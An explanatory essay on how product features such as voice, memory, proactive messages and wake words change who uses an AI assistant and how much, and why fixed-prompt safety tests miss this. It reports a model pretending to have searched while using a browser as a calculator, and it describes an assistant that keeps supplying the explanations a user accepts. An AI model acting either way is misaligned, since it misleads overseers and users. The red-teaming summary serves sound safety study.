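# Safety testing of AI product features that change who uses a model and how much

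## The product features and how AI models are usually tested

An AI assistant such as OpenAI's ChatGPT combines a language model, which produces the replies, with a product built around it. The product consists of the app, the microphone, the stored notes about the user, the filters, the notifications and the default settings. A deployment feature is a part of the product that the company can switch on or off without retraining the model.

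Safety testing of deployment features aims to find out whether adding a feature makes the product more or less harmful. This differs from testing a model, because a feature can leave every answer as good as before and still change who uses the assistant, when, for how long and about what. A deployed model's interaction distribution is its mix of users, topics, settings, conversation lengths and frequencies of use. A chatbot that office workers use on weekday mornings for help with spreadsheets has a different interaction distribution from the same chatbot speaking aloud in the kitchen of a family with small children.

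OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users, so a feature that changes how even one per cent of them use the company's products would affect 12 million people. Four features could plausibly cause such a shift: full-duplex voice, persistent memory, proactive messages and hands-free activation.

### Full-duplex voice

A full-duplex voice system listens and talks at the same time and decides when to respond. The French laboratory Kyutai released an early one, Moshi, in 2024. OpenAI added full-duplex voice to ChatGPT on 8 July 2026, with GPT-Live-1 for paying users and the smaller GPT-Live-1 mini for everyone else.

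OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) compares the system with two earlier ones. The original ChatGPT Voice used three models in sequence, one to transcribe the user's speech, a language model to write a reply, and a third to read the reply aloud. It was slow, and information could get lost between the models. Its successor, Advanced Voice Mode, handled sound within one model but waited for silence before answering, so it could mistake a short pause or a noise in the room for the end of the user's turn. GPT-Live processes incoming sound continuously, even while it speaks. Many times a second it chooses whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or use a tool, and it can say "mhmm" while the user is still talking. It passes harder questions to a text model, which was GPT-5.5 at launch, and continues the conversation until the result arrives.

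Full-duplex voice fits the definition of a deployment feature imperfectly, because OpenAI trained new models for it. But much of what the company has added since is clearly product work. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, users can continue a voice conversation while they are in another app or the phone is locked. If the conversation seems inactive, ChatGPT checks whether anyone is still there and ends the session if nobody answers. In September, the company set the daily GPT-Live-1 allowance at three hours on its Plus plan and 15 hours on the $100 Pro plan, with no limit on the $200 Pro plan. In October, it added new voices for French, German, Hindi, Japanese, Korean and Mexican Spanish.

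All of this affects exposure, meaning how many people use the system and how much, measured in users, conversations or minutes. People who type slowly or read poorly can use a spoken assistant, as can children who can't yet read or type. People can also use it when their hands are busy. When GPT-Live launched, OpenAI said that more than 150 million people a week were using ChatGPT features such as Voice and Dictation, and gave the examples of practising a language, telling bedtime stories and chatting on the way to work. Dictation only turns speech into typed text, so the number of people holding spoken conversations must be lower.

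Work is also moving towards voice. Fortune (2026) described a desktop version in which the user starts several tasks by voice and keeps talking "while you make coffee or work on something else". Axios' *OpenAI bets voice will become AI's primary interface with new models* (2026) reported that OpenAI sees GPT-Live as a step towards making voice the main way people use AI. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) announced a release that has let outside developers build on the model since September, so other companies can now put full-duplex speech into the apps and settings they choose.

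People may also talk about different subjects. A voice feature that waits through pauses and signals attention might lead them to discuss more personal subjects than they would in a text box, but this is a guess that hasn't been measured.

### Persistent memory

A language model by itself retains nothing from one conversation to the next. It works from its training and its context, which is the text it receives, including the company's instructions, the conversation so far and any attached files. Persistent memory is information about a user that the product stores from earlier conversations and adds as text to the context of later ones, without changing the model itself. If a user asks "What should I cook tonight?", the model might receive the question along with notes that the user is vegetarian, has two children and lost a job in March.

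The current version of ChatGPT's memory feature dates from June 2026. The previous version kept a list of saved memories that users had to tidy themselves, and entries became outdated or contradicted each other. The new version runs a process OpenAI calls "dreaming", which Thurrott quotes the company as saying can "automatically curate memories in the background by referencing chat history". OpenAI's *Dreaming* presents the benefit as conversations that begin from shared context. Users can read and correct a summary of what the system holds about them, turn memory off, or open a temporary chat, which doesn't use memory by default. OpenAI started with Plus and Pro subscribers in the United States, doubled the memory capacity on those plans, and said free users and other countries would follow within weeks.

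Memory probably changes who uses a model less than voice does. It more likely affects how often people return and what they return to discuss. Users don't have to explain a divorce or a diagnosis again, so a discussion that used to end when they closed the chat can continue for months. A user who has built up a year of context also has some reason not to switch to a competing product.

Memory can also change the model's answers, which makes it harder to reason about than a notification. With memory on, two people who type the same words send the model different input. A safety test that uses only the typed words therefore covers a situation that users with memory on may rarely be in.

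### Proactive messages

A proactive message is one the assistant sends without being asked in that moment. OpenAI announced ChatGPT Pulse, its first large product to send such messages, on 25 September 2025 with the line "Now ChatGPT can start the conversation" (*Introducing ChatGPT Pulse*, 2025). Pulse was first released on mobile phones to subscribers of the expensive Pro plan.

OpenAI's help page, *ChatGPT Pulse*, describes how the product worked. Each night, ChatGPT did research for the user, and in the morning it delivered the results as visual cards. It chose topics based on the user's memories, past reactions to cards, direct requests, news, and, if connected, email and calendar. For example, someone who had once asked about urban gardening might receive advice on tomato varieties. Pulse ran only if memory was on. Each topic went through safety checks for harmful content, but those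 checks did not assess whether getting cards every day was good for the user.

OpenAI has retired Pulse. It announced the decision on 17 June 2026, gave Pro users 14 more days of access, and moved the function into scheduled tasks. The user sets up a task once, such as a morning briefing or monitoring a web page, and ChatGPT then reports back on schedule or when it finds something worth reporting. OpenAI said it learned from Pulse that proactive help works best when it is personalised, leads to action and lets the user steer, but it gave no figures to support this. At the June release, tasks could run no more than once an hour, and tasks that nobody attends to may pause automatically.

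OpenAI introduced a fuller successor, an always-on agent called a dot, on 29 September. A dot has its own cloud computer and keeps working between conversations. At the end of October, OpenAI began letting dots send unprompted text messages to Pro users in the United States through the phone's ordinary messaging app. On 2 December it opened dots to Plus subscribers worldwide, and it promises in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* that they will "find ways to help before you ask", such as by noticing a jump in an internet bill. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that a dot can also send emails and make purchases if the user gives it access to the accounts, and that the move to Plus cut the entry price from $100 a month to $20.

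When a chatbot only answers, the user decides when to talk and what about. With proactive messages, the product partly decides both. These messages may bring back people who had stopped using the product, raise the number of conversations per week, and steer those conversations towards whatever the selection system rates as interesting. They also depend on the other features. A dot that sends texts uses the same memory as the one in the app, so a company that launches proactive messages is usually launching a combination of features.

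### Hands-free activation

Hands-free activation lets a person start talking to a device without touching it, commonly by saying a wake word. A small detector on the device checks the most recent sound for one phrase, and the assistant starts receiving audio only after a match. OpenAI staff used the phrase "Hey Chat" in press demonstrations of GPT-Live, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new GPT-Live lets ChatGPT listen and speak at the same time*.

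Continuous listening, which some wearable recorders use, does not wait for a wake word. The system receives all the sound and must work out from it whether to respond. GPT-Live works this way once a session is open. A user can ask it to stay quiet and listen, and it has to separate that user's voice from nearby conversations. A product can therefore use a wake word to open a session and continuous listening within it.

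Either method can produce a false activation, in which a device starts to record or respond when nobody meant to address it. A wake-word detector can activate falsely when something on television or in a passing remark sounds enough like the wake phrase. A system that listens continuously can do so when it misinterprets what it hears, for example by answering a question that one person in the room asked another.

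Of the four features, this one changes who the users are the most, since anyone within earshot can become one, including guests and children who never opened an account or agreed to any terms. It also makes brief, casual requests easier at any hour. Conversations become harder to count, because a typed chat has a clear beginning and end, while an evening with a listening device could count as one conversation or thirty, depending on how an analyst divides it.

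### The standard safety test

Most safety testing of language models follows one recipe. The developer assembles a fixed set of prompts, sorted into categories such as self-harm, violence or sexual content, and runs the model on each. A grader then marks every reply as acceptable or not under a written policy. The grader may be a person, though it is often another language model. The result for each category is a pass rate:

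pass rate = acceptable replies ÷ prompts in the set

Suppose a test set has 500 prompts about self-harm and the grader accepts 460 of the replies, a pass rate of 0.92. If the prompts are a random sample from some larger pool, the usual 95 per cent margin of error is about 2.4 percentage points either way. That margin covers chance variation in which prompts were drawn from the pool, but not any difference between the pool and what people actually ask.

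OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the July launch, describes how the company adapted the usual testing method to speech. For one test set, OpenAI took real recordings from users who had agreed to share them, transcribed the audio, generated the new model's response and graded it. For a second set, it wrote prompts based on its own safety policies and converted them into synthetic speech. Both tests are offline, meaning they run on stored or generated conversations with no live user. OpenAI compared the new model with the models behind Advanced Voice Mode.

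OpenAI built the first set around cases that the older voice models had handled badly, and it warns that the scores are "not prevalence weighted". Prevalence is the share of real users or conversations with a given problem. A model with a pass rate of 0.92 fails 8 per cent of these deliberately hard prompts. The test can't measure the share of real conversations that go wrong, which might be a hundred times smaller.

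Still, a fixed test set lets a developer compare two models on the same material before releasing either. It also covers situations so rare that a random sample of ordinary traffic would contain hardly any of them. This makes it a sensible way to check whether a new model answers a suicidal message worse than the old one did.

The usual testing is limited by what it holds constant or leaves out. It omits the interface, so a grader who reads transcripts scores only the words, even though the same sentence can affect a person differently in a warm voice than on a screen. It often omits the user's history too, since a typical prompt comes with no earlier conversation or memories. OpenAI's recorded prompts are a partial exception because they often include longer interaction histories.

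The test also doesn't account for how much each person uses the assistant. It counts each prompt once, whether the person talks to the assistant for two minutes a month or uses up a three-hour allowance every day. If harm builds up over many individually acceptable replies, as it might with emotional reliance (unhealthy dependence on, or attachment to, an AI system), a reply-by-reply score can stay high as the harm grows. The test leaves out the person's circumstances too, such as whether they are alone at three in the morning, driving, or seven years old and using a parent's phone.

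### Model-level and system-level tests

A model-level test scores a model's answers to chosen prompts, outside the product people use. A system-level test examines the whole product, including its memory, interface, filters and default settings.

The GPT-Live card reports tests run with different parts of the product in place. For red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, OpenAI removed all the system-level protections to see how well the model's training alone would prevent it. For graded evaluations, it left delegation to the larger text model switched on because users would have it. The finished product also runs automated checks on the user's speech and the model's output during the conversation. These checks can steer or interrupt a reply, play a spoken safety message, show support resources as text or end the call.

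A safety score for the model alone can overstate the product's risk if the product has a filter that would have caught the bad reply. It can also understate the risk, because something in the product, such as a page of stored memories, may push the model towards an answer it would not have given in an empty context.

System-level results also go out of date quickly because the system keeps changing. The card describes GPT-Live as of 8 July. In it, OpenAI judges the cybersecurity risk to be low partly because the models lack broad independent access to tools, and commits to reassessing before enabling more access. By 23 September, voice users could use plugins and connected apps and, in ChatGPT's work mode, have the assistant operate a browser. Tests of the July product did not cover voice combined with these tools.

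Even current system-level tests usually run on conversations that someone selected. Testers can turn on memory, voice and every filter, but they still choose who is speaking, how often and about what. After launch, users decide these things, and the feature being tested may change what they decide.

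## How a feature can change total harm while the model stays the same

After launch, the number of unsafe replies depends on users' choices as well as on the model. A short formula separates the two. Sort the conversations into types, such as homework, cooking and emotional distress. Each type makes up some share of the total and has a conditional failure rate, which is the share of conversations of that type in which the system responds unsafely. Then:

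expected failures = number of conversations × sum over types of (share of the type × its conditional failure rate)

Some failures are worse than others. A wrong oven temperature ruins a cake, while an encouraging reply to someone planning suicide may lead to their death. To estimate total harm from failures, a company can multiply each type's term by a severity weight before adding the terms. People have to choose those weights because no test can supply them.

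A feature can raise the number of conversations, change the mix of conversation types, or change the failure rate within a type. The standard test with fixed prompts can detect only a change in the failure rate.

### A worked example

A hypothetical assistant gains a voice feature. Both before and after the launch, its model fails in 1 per cent of conversations about distress and in 0.01 per cent of all others.

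| Per week | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 million | 1.2 million |
| Conversations per user | 5 | 7 |
| All conversations | 5 million | 8.4 million |
| Share about distress | 1% | 2% |
| Failures in distress conversations | 500 | 1,680 |
| Failures in other conversations | 495 | about 823 |
| Total failures | 995 | about 2,503 |

Failures rise to about 2.5 times their old level. Volume grows from 5 million to 8.4 million, which multiplies failures by 1.68. The change in the mix of uses multiplies them by about 1.50, because the average failure rate rises from 0.0199 to 0.0298 per cent when the share of use involving distress doubles. The company could still get the same score on the same test set at both dates, because the model has not changed.

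How bad the change looks depends on which measure the company uses. Failures per conversation rise by about 50 per cent, failures per user by about 110 per cent, and total failures by about 150 per cent. The rate per conversation can also fall while total failures rise. Suppose hands-free activation then added 5 million weekly requests for timers and recipes, with the usual failure rate of 0.01 per cent. Total failures would rise by another 500, but the rate per conversation would drop from 0.0298 to 0.0224 per cent.

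Weighting failures by severity also changes the calculated increase in harm. If a failure in a distress conversation counts ten times as much as any other, the voice launch multiplies total harm by 3.2 instead of 2.5.

The example assumes that voice makes people talk more, which randomised trials can check. It also assumes that the failure rates stay the same, but a feature such as memory may raise or lower them. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, point out that the parts of a product, such as memory, filters and personal settings, can amplify, dampen or cancel one another's effects. A feature can therefore lower harm. For example, a stored note that a user is recovering from an eating disorder might lead the model to leave calorie targets out of a meal plan. In the worked example, though, the failure rate in distress conversations would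 have to fall from 1 per cent to about 0.1 per cent to bring the weekly total back to 995.

The formula also leaves out what would have happened without the feature. The launch adds 118,000 distress conversations a week, of which 1,180 go wrong. In some of the other 116,820, people who had nobody else to ask at that hour may have got useful advice. Whether the feature does more harm than good depends on how much those conversations help and what people would have done instead, and a count of failures doesn't measure either.

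### What a clean test can rule out

A company that tests a model and finds no failures can't conclude that the failure rate is zero. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) makes the same point about surgeons who reported operations with no deaths or complications. It recommends a formula, credited to Hanley and now commonly known as the rule of three. If an event hasn't happened in n cases, and n is above 30, the upper limit of the 95 per cent confidence interval for its probability is 3/n.

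If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n tests in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The rule comes from setting that chance to 5 per cent and solving for p, which gives roughly 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

If 10,000 tests produce no failures, the failure rate could therefore still be as high as 0.03 per cent. In 8.4 million weekly conversations, that is about 2,520 failures, slightly more than the 2,503 the invented assistant produces after its launch. That assistant would have no failures in a random test of 10,000 conversations about one time in twenty. To rule out a rate above one in a million, the company would need 3 million tests without a failure.

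The rule also applies to subgroups. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, an article on drug safety, gives age and gender groups as examples. For an assistant, the subgroups are types of conversation. A random sample of 10,000 conversations from the new mix would include only about 200 about distress, and even if none of those failed, the true failure rate for distress conversations could still be as high as 1.5 per cent. Testers would do better to collect distress conversations deliberately. If 3,000 of them produced no failures, the upper limit would fall to 0.1 per cent, about the rate at which the hypothetical launch would add no failures overall.

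Adding such limits together creates a different problem. In the random sample, the 200 distress conversations give an upper limit of 2,520 weekly failures in conversations of that type, and the 9,800 others give the same limit for the rest. The sum is 5,040, twice the limit for the sample as a whole. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* identifies this as a shortcoming of the rule, because combining several upper limits makes the result more pessimistic than the stated 5 per cent level.

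*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for using small tests to forecast risk across many more queries. Evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. A query that gets a safe reply once may still get an unsafe one on the thousandth attempt. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, estimated each test query's probability of getting an unsafe reply, then used the ten highest probabilities to extrapolate the highest one in a much larger set. They used 900 queries designed to extract information about dangerous chemicals and biological agents to forecast the risk at 90,000 queries, and 86 per cent of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure.

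That is useful for rare failures at large scale. But Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, and a new feature may make that assumption false.

### Reusing old results for a new mix

If a company knows how the mix of conversations will change, it can sometimes correct for the change without running new tests. It multiplies the failure rate it measured for each type by that type's new share, then adds the results. Statisticians make the same correction with single conversations by weighting each old result by the new share of its type divided by the old share. In the worked example, each old distress conversation counts twice (2 per cent divided by 1 per cent) and each other conversation counts 0.99 times. The weighted average is 0.0298 per cent, the correct rate after launch.

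*Importance Sampling is All You Need* (2025) applies this kind of reweighting to programming tasks, using a model's results on an existing benchmark to predict its score on a new one. The method relies on the fact that, when the model and scoring are fixed, average performance depends only on the mix of prompts.

*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) explains, in discussing automated graders, that two conditions have to hold. The outcome for a given input must stay the same, and the old data must cover every kind of input in the new mix. A memory feature can break the first condition because the same typed question may now get a different reply. Hands-free activation can break the second by bringing in people who never used the product before.

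Suppose preschool children start using the invented assistant and make up 0.5 per cent of conversations, but no old test involved such a child. Their weight would be 0.5 per cent divided by zero, so the old results can't be reweighted to estimate how often the assistant would fail with them. These children would hold 42,000 conversations a week. A failure rate of 0.01 per cent would mean about four failures a week, and a rate of 5 per cent would mean 2,100. Having very few old tests of a type of conversation is nearly as bad as having none. If a type appeared once in 10,000 old tests and now makes up 1 per cent of traffic, that one result counts a hundred times.

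Results from testing a model on one group's prompts may also not hold for another group. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, studied this with WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with OpenAI models. They trained small models on prompts from one period, user group or region, tested them on prompts from another, and compared them with models trained on prompts from the same period, group or region as the test. In the user-group comparisons, the model trained on a different group lost 88 per cent of the time on average. Prompts differed more between regions than between periods. A similarity score, on which lower numbers mean less overlap, averaged 0.05 between regions and 0.54 between periods. They measured the quality of small models' answers, so their figures can't be read as safety failure rates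 for ChatGPT, but the figures do show how much results can depend on which users are in a sample.

The largest published test of forecasting from real traffic is OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The team took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. An automated grader counted the bad replies, and the team compared these forecasts with real traffic after release. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. Where the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts got the direction right 84 per cent of the time. For the types of disallowed content that OpenAI also tests with deliberately hard prompts, the forecasts got the direction right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for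 the hard prompts.

The forecasts of exact rates were less reliable. For GPT-5.4, they did no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as under the previous model. The worst forecast was too low by a factor of 21. It was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated and real technical environments. With a perfect simulation, the largest error caused by the change in conversations would have been a factor of about 2.5.

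The mix of conversations can still matter. Williams and colleagues changed the model while holding the conversations fixed, but a feature launch can change the conversations even if the model stays the same. They warn against reading their results as evidence of robustness to "step-changes in model affordances", meaning sudden changes in what the model can do or reach. When they replaced recent ChatGPT traffic with WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024, the typical error grew from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44.

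Simulations can also miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for the skew. They add that this wouldn't be enough if a new capability creates risks that old conversations don't bring out.

### When the launch changes the data

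Reweighting requires the new mix, which the company may not know until the feature is live. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a mathematical theory of cases in which deploying a model changes the data it later receives. In the paper's opening example, a bank predicts that a loan applicant may default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

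In ordinary machine learning, the developer looks for model settings θ that give the lowest average loss on a fixed distribution of data. Perdomo and colleagues replace the fixed distribution with D(θ), the distribution that results from deploying a model with settings θ. They call the average loss on it the performative risk:

PR(θ) = average of loss(Z; θ), with Z drawn from D(θ)

The theory also applies to deployment features if θ includes the settings of the whole product, such as whether memory is on. A test on last month's conversations measures how the new product performs on the old product's data, but the company needs to know how it will perform on the conversations people have with the new product.

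A company that tests two versions of a feature on the same traffic can choose the one that causes more total harm. Suppose it is choosing between a warm voice and a plain one, and counts only failures in conversations about distress. In every million conversations, the warm voice attracts 20,000 about distress and the plain voice 10,000. The warm voice fails in 0.8 per cent of them and the plain voice in 1 per cent. A test on current traffic will favour the warm voice, whichever voice is live. On the warm voice's traffic, the warm voice fails 160 times and the plain voice 200 times. On the plain voice's traffic, the warm voice fails 80 times and the plain voice 100 times. But when each voice handles the traffic it attracts, the warm voice causes 160 failures and the plain voice 100.

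Perdomo and colleagues would call the warm voice performatively stable, because it is the best choice for the data it produces. The plain voice is performatively optimal, because it has the lowest risk when each option faces its own data. Constant retesting on recent traffic leads to the stable choice, which may not be the optimal one. (The plain voice would still not be better for the world if the 10,000 people it failed to attract went without help they needed.)

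Perdomo and colleagues also proved that repeated retraining settles on a stable point if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex and the data change only slightly when the model changes. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of later work, reports that researchers have since extended the approach to neural networks and developed variants that prevent large jumps between rounds or protect underrepresented groups.

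The 2020 theory assumes that the same model produces the same data whenever a company deploys it, which fits consumer products badly. People may play with a new voice for a week and then forget it, or need months to start confiding in it. Data from the first two weeks could therefore overstate or understate later use.

### Effects on people and effects that build up

So far, a failure has meant an unsafe reply, whatever its effect on the person who hears it. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) proposes testing at three layers. The capability layer covers what the system produces, such as how often it states falsehoods. The human interaction layer covers how the system affects the people using it, such as whether they believe the falsehoods. The systemic impact layer covers wider effects, such as a loss of trust in the news.

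Researchers at Google DeepMind call capability tests critical but insufficient, because whether an output does harm depends on who uses the system, for what purpose and in what circumstances. In the harm formula, capability tests help estimate the conditional failure rate, and studies of users help set the severity weight.

The systemic layer matters because some effects are too small to detect in individual users. If a feature raised each user's chance of becoming socially withdrawn by 0.1 percentage points, a study with 1,000 people in each group would almost certainly miss it, but among 1.2 million users, 1,200 more people would become withdrawn. When Weidinger and colleagues reviewed safety evaluations in October 2023, they found few at the human interaction or systemic layer, and only four public ones for audio output. Developers have since done more speech testing, including for GPT-Live.

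Another weakness of the harm formula is that it adds up conversations as if each were a separate event. In the worked example, the average user goes from five conversations a week to seven. Every user might have added two, or a tenth of users might have added twenty while the rest added none. The formula gives the same total in both cases, but if harm builds up with use, the second could be much worse.

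*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, an October 2026 position paper by Li, Jiang and Liu, argues that accumulative risks should be taken seriously. It describes someone who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply acknowledges the person's distress, offers a plausible reading and breaks no rule. Over many sessions, though, the assistant may learn which explanations the person accepts and keep supplying them, until the person finds it harder to consider others.

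Li and colleagues use the term "trajectory neglect" for underestimating harms of this kind. They argue that finding nothing unacceptable in a sample of a system's outputs does not show that the system is safe for sustained use. They apply this even to samples of long conversations if the grader labels only the final answer, which is how OpenAI graded its simulated deployments.

One proposal is for evaluators to test the whole system on full interaction histories, varying the order in which a user discloses things, the gaps between sessions, the topics and the memory settings. Tests with simulated users can show whether the system gives more certain answers to a question that is still unresolved, or reuses a vulnerability it inferred about the user weeks earlier, but they can't show that a real person became dependent.

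The argument is a hypothesis about AI drawn from research on social media, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. Repeated use can also help someone learn a language or get through a difficult month, so more use isn't necessarily harmful. They respond to the objection that such studies are slow and expensive by saying that the amount of evidence needed should depend on the product's role. A tool for one isolated task needs less evidence than a personal adviser that remembers everything. This is reasonable, although a general-purpose assistant with memory can become a personal adviser without anyone deciding that it should.

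### Whether safety belongs to the model

*AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) comes close to arguing that testing the model alone is a mistake, because so much depends on users and settings. Its main example is phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into opening a harmful link. The text of a phishing email can be identical to that of an ordinary work email, and the harmful part is the web page behind the link, which the model never sees. A model could therefore reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. The paper concludes that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, for example in email scanners.

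Their claim is narrower than the title suggests. The essay is mainly about misuse, and they say the argument applies less strongly to accidents and other failures. They concede that some outputs, such as sexual images of children, are harmful however they are used, and that models should refuse to produce them. They also say that red teaming and training models to behave well aren't useless.

In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its setting, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. There is a good case for model-level measures. If a model can explain how to make a nerve agent, every product built on it has that capability from the start. Training the model to refuse such requests also gives some protection in all those products,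 including ones from outside developers who add no filters. Without model-level tests, each developer would have to find the same dangers separately.

However, trained refusals carry over to new settings less reliably than knowledge does, because what surrounds the model can change its behaviour. Neumann and Singh describe a hypothetical workplace chatbot to which an employee writes "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines, a separate service classifies the case as a mental health crisis, and the model writes a reply suited to a crisis. The employee's passing remark leads to a formal report. A test of the model alone would find nothing wrong, since the model responded properly to what it received.

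*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026), a perspective piece without new data, goes further than O'Keefe and treats safety as emerging from the whole deployment, including memory and the organisation that runs it. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) offers more useful vocabulary for the dispute. It uses "upstream" for work on what a model can do in general, such as explaining how to make bombs, and "downstream" for the traditional engineering practice of assessing a system where people will use it, such as a self-driving car on particular roads at particular speeds.

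How well earlier tests of a model apply to a new product feature depends on the harm. If the model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, that result is still useful after the company adds a new voice, though it needs rechecking if the feature also changes the model's inputs or which tools it can use. A test showing that the model gives kind and sensible replies to lonely people is much less useful for judging a feature that leads them to talk to it for three hours a day.

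## Tests before release with spoken prompts, simulated users and user profiles

OpenAI was worried about voice and attachment before it had full-duplex speech. In its 2024 system card for GPT-4o, the model behind Advanced Voice Mode, the company reported that some early testers had spoken to the model as if they shared a bond with it, and said a humanlike voice might strengthen that tendency. OpenAI introduced a benchmark for emotional reliance in October 2025 with its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), and had a spoken version by the time GPT-Live launched in July 2026.

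### Recorded and synthetic speech

OpenAI scored GPT-Live on recorded and synthetic speech. It removed personal details from the recordings, but people who confide something painful may still be less willing to share their recordings, so the set could underrepresent the conversations that matter most for these tests. OpenAI based the synthetic prompts on its safety policies and aimed them at rare situations and borderline cases.

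The table shows the share of acceptable responses, with the full-size Advanced Voice Mode model as the "old" one.

| Category | Recordings, old | Recordings, GPT-Live-1 | Synthetic, old | Synthetic, GPT-Live-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
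| Sexual content | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

GPT-Live-1 did much better than the old model on illicit behaviour and self-harm, on both the synthetic prompts and the recordings. On emotional reliance, it did better on the synthetic prompts and worse on the recordings. On mental health, it did much better on the synthetic prompts and no better on the recordings. GPT-Live-1 mini, the smaller model that free users get, scored 0.78 for emotional reliance on the recordings, the same as its predecessor. On the synthetic prompts, it scored 0.89, up from its predecessor's 0.72.

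OpenAI notes that the fall from 0.88 to 0.82 is not statistically significant, but the newer model may still have performed worse. The failure rate on these prompts rose from 12 to 18 per cent. The card doesn't give the number of prompts, but if the two models' results were independent, a fall of this size would have been significant with about 270 or more, so the set was probably smaller. With 200 prompts, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the change in score would run from a fall of 13 percentage points to a rise of one.

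The fall in GPT-Live-1's emotional reliance score is also harder to dismiss because OpenAI built the test set around the old voice models' failures, which tends to raise a new model's score relative to theirs. Suppose two models each fail on 10 per cent of prompts, but on different ones. If a tester keeps only the prompts that the old model failed, the new model will look far better without being any safer overall. GPT-Live-1 presumably had some of this advantage and still scored lower on emotional reliance. The selection may also explain some of its gain on illicit behaviour.

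### Why the two sets disagree

OpenAI explains that the synthetic prompts test clear, deliberately constructed risks. The recordings more often contain ambiguous context, long histories and users who keep steering the model towards an unsafe answer. Failures on the recordings can be subtler and less severe, but OpenAI still considers them important.

This applies especially to emotional reliance. A prompt written from a policy might have a user say that the assistant is the only friend they need, and a model trained on the same policy can learn to respond by encouraging other friendships. A real user may never say anything so explicit, and may just talk about their day, every day, to an assistant that gets a little more affectionate each time. The score on synthetic prompts mainly shows that the model has learned the rule, while the recordings show more about whether it can identify when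 the rule applies.

The recordings are therefore the more informative set for a company worried about attachment, although they can't give a failure rate for real use either. If one voice conversation in 1,000 is as difficult as the recorded prompts on emotional reliance, an 18 per cent failure rate on those prompts would mean a failure in 0.018 per cent of all voice conversations. If the share were one in 50, the figure would be 0.36 per cent. The test doesn't measure this share, and a more natural voice could increase it.

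The scores also measure little of what was new in GPT-Live. OpenAI graded the safety of the responses, and the card has no separate score for their tone or timing. A test that scores the content of replies could miss a full-duplex system saying "mhmm" while someone describes a plan to stop taking their medication, which the person may hear as agreement. It could also miss the system interrupting someone who has finally started to talk.

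### Red teaming and live checks

OpenAI's internal and external red teamers tested the model in several languages and without the product's system-level protections. They began with a version that had no safety training, to establish a baseline, and did two more rounds as OpenAI added safeguards. They tried childlike voices, impersonation, scams, distorted audio, attempts to make the model identify a speaker, and conversations about self-harm and emotional reliance.

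The early results showed that the model already followed policy on voice cloning and impersonation. OpenAI concentrated its fixes on sexual content, self-harm and emotional reliance, and reports that the later rounds confirmed the fixes were robust. It doesn't say how many attempts the testers made or how many succeeded, so outsiders can't compare this conclusion with the lower score on the recordings. Red teaming is good at finding failures, including ones that nobody thought to put in a test set, but because the testers are trying to cause failures, their results don't show how often ordinary users would run into them.

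The live checks could make the finished product considerably safer than the model alone. If they caught half of the unsafe replies in the emotional reliance recordings, the failure rate would fall from 18 to 9 per cent. But the card doesn't report how many unsafe replies the checks catch, or how often they interrupt a harmless conversation. Speech is harder to check than text because an app can hold back a written reply until a filter has checked it, while a caller may already have heard half of a bad sentence before the check reacts. Ending a call can also harm a caller who is in distress and has nobody else to talk to.

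Apart from these tests and a review of catastrophic risks, the card has no results on how GPT-Live affects its users. It doesn't report whether people talk for longer than they did with the old voice mode, whether different people use it, or whether users are lonelier or better off after a month. It compares GPT-Live only with earlier voice models, so even perfect scores wouldn't show whether talking to ChatGPT is riskier than typing to it.

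OpenAI has already replaced the model for some users. According to *OpenAI向开发者开放GPT-Live-1.1语音模型* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Plus and Pro subscribers have had GPT-Live-1.1 since 15 October, and outside developers got access in November. The new model recognises letters and numbers more reliably and follows instructions better. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a separate system card for it, and the July scores shouldn't be applied to the new model.

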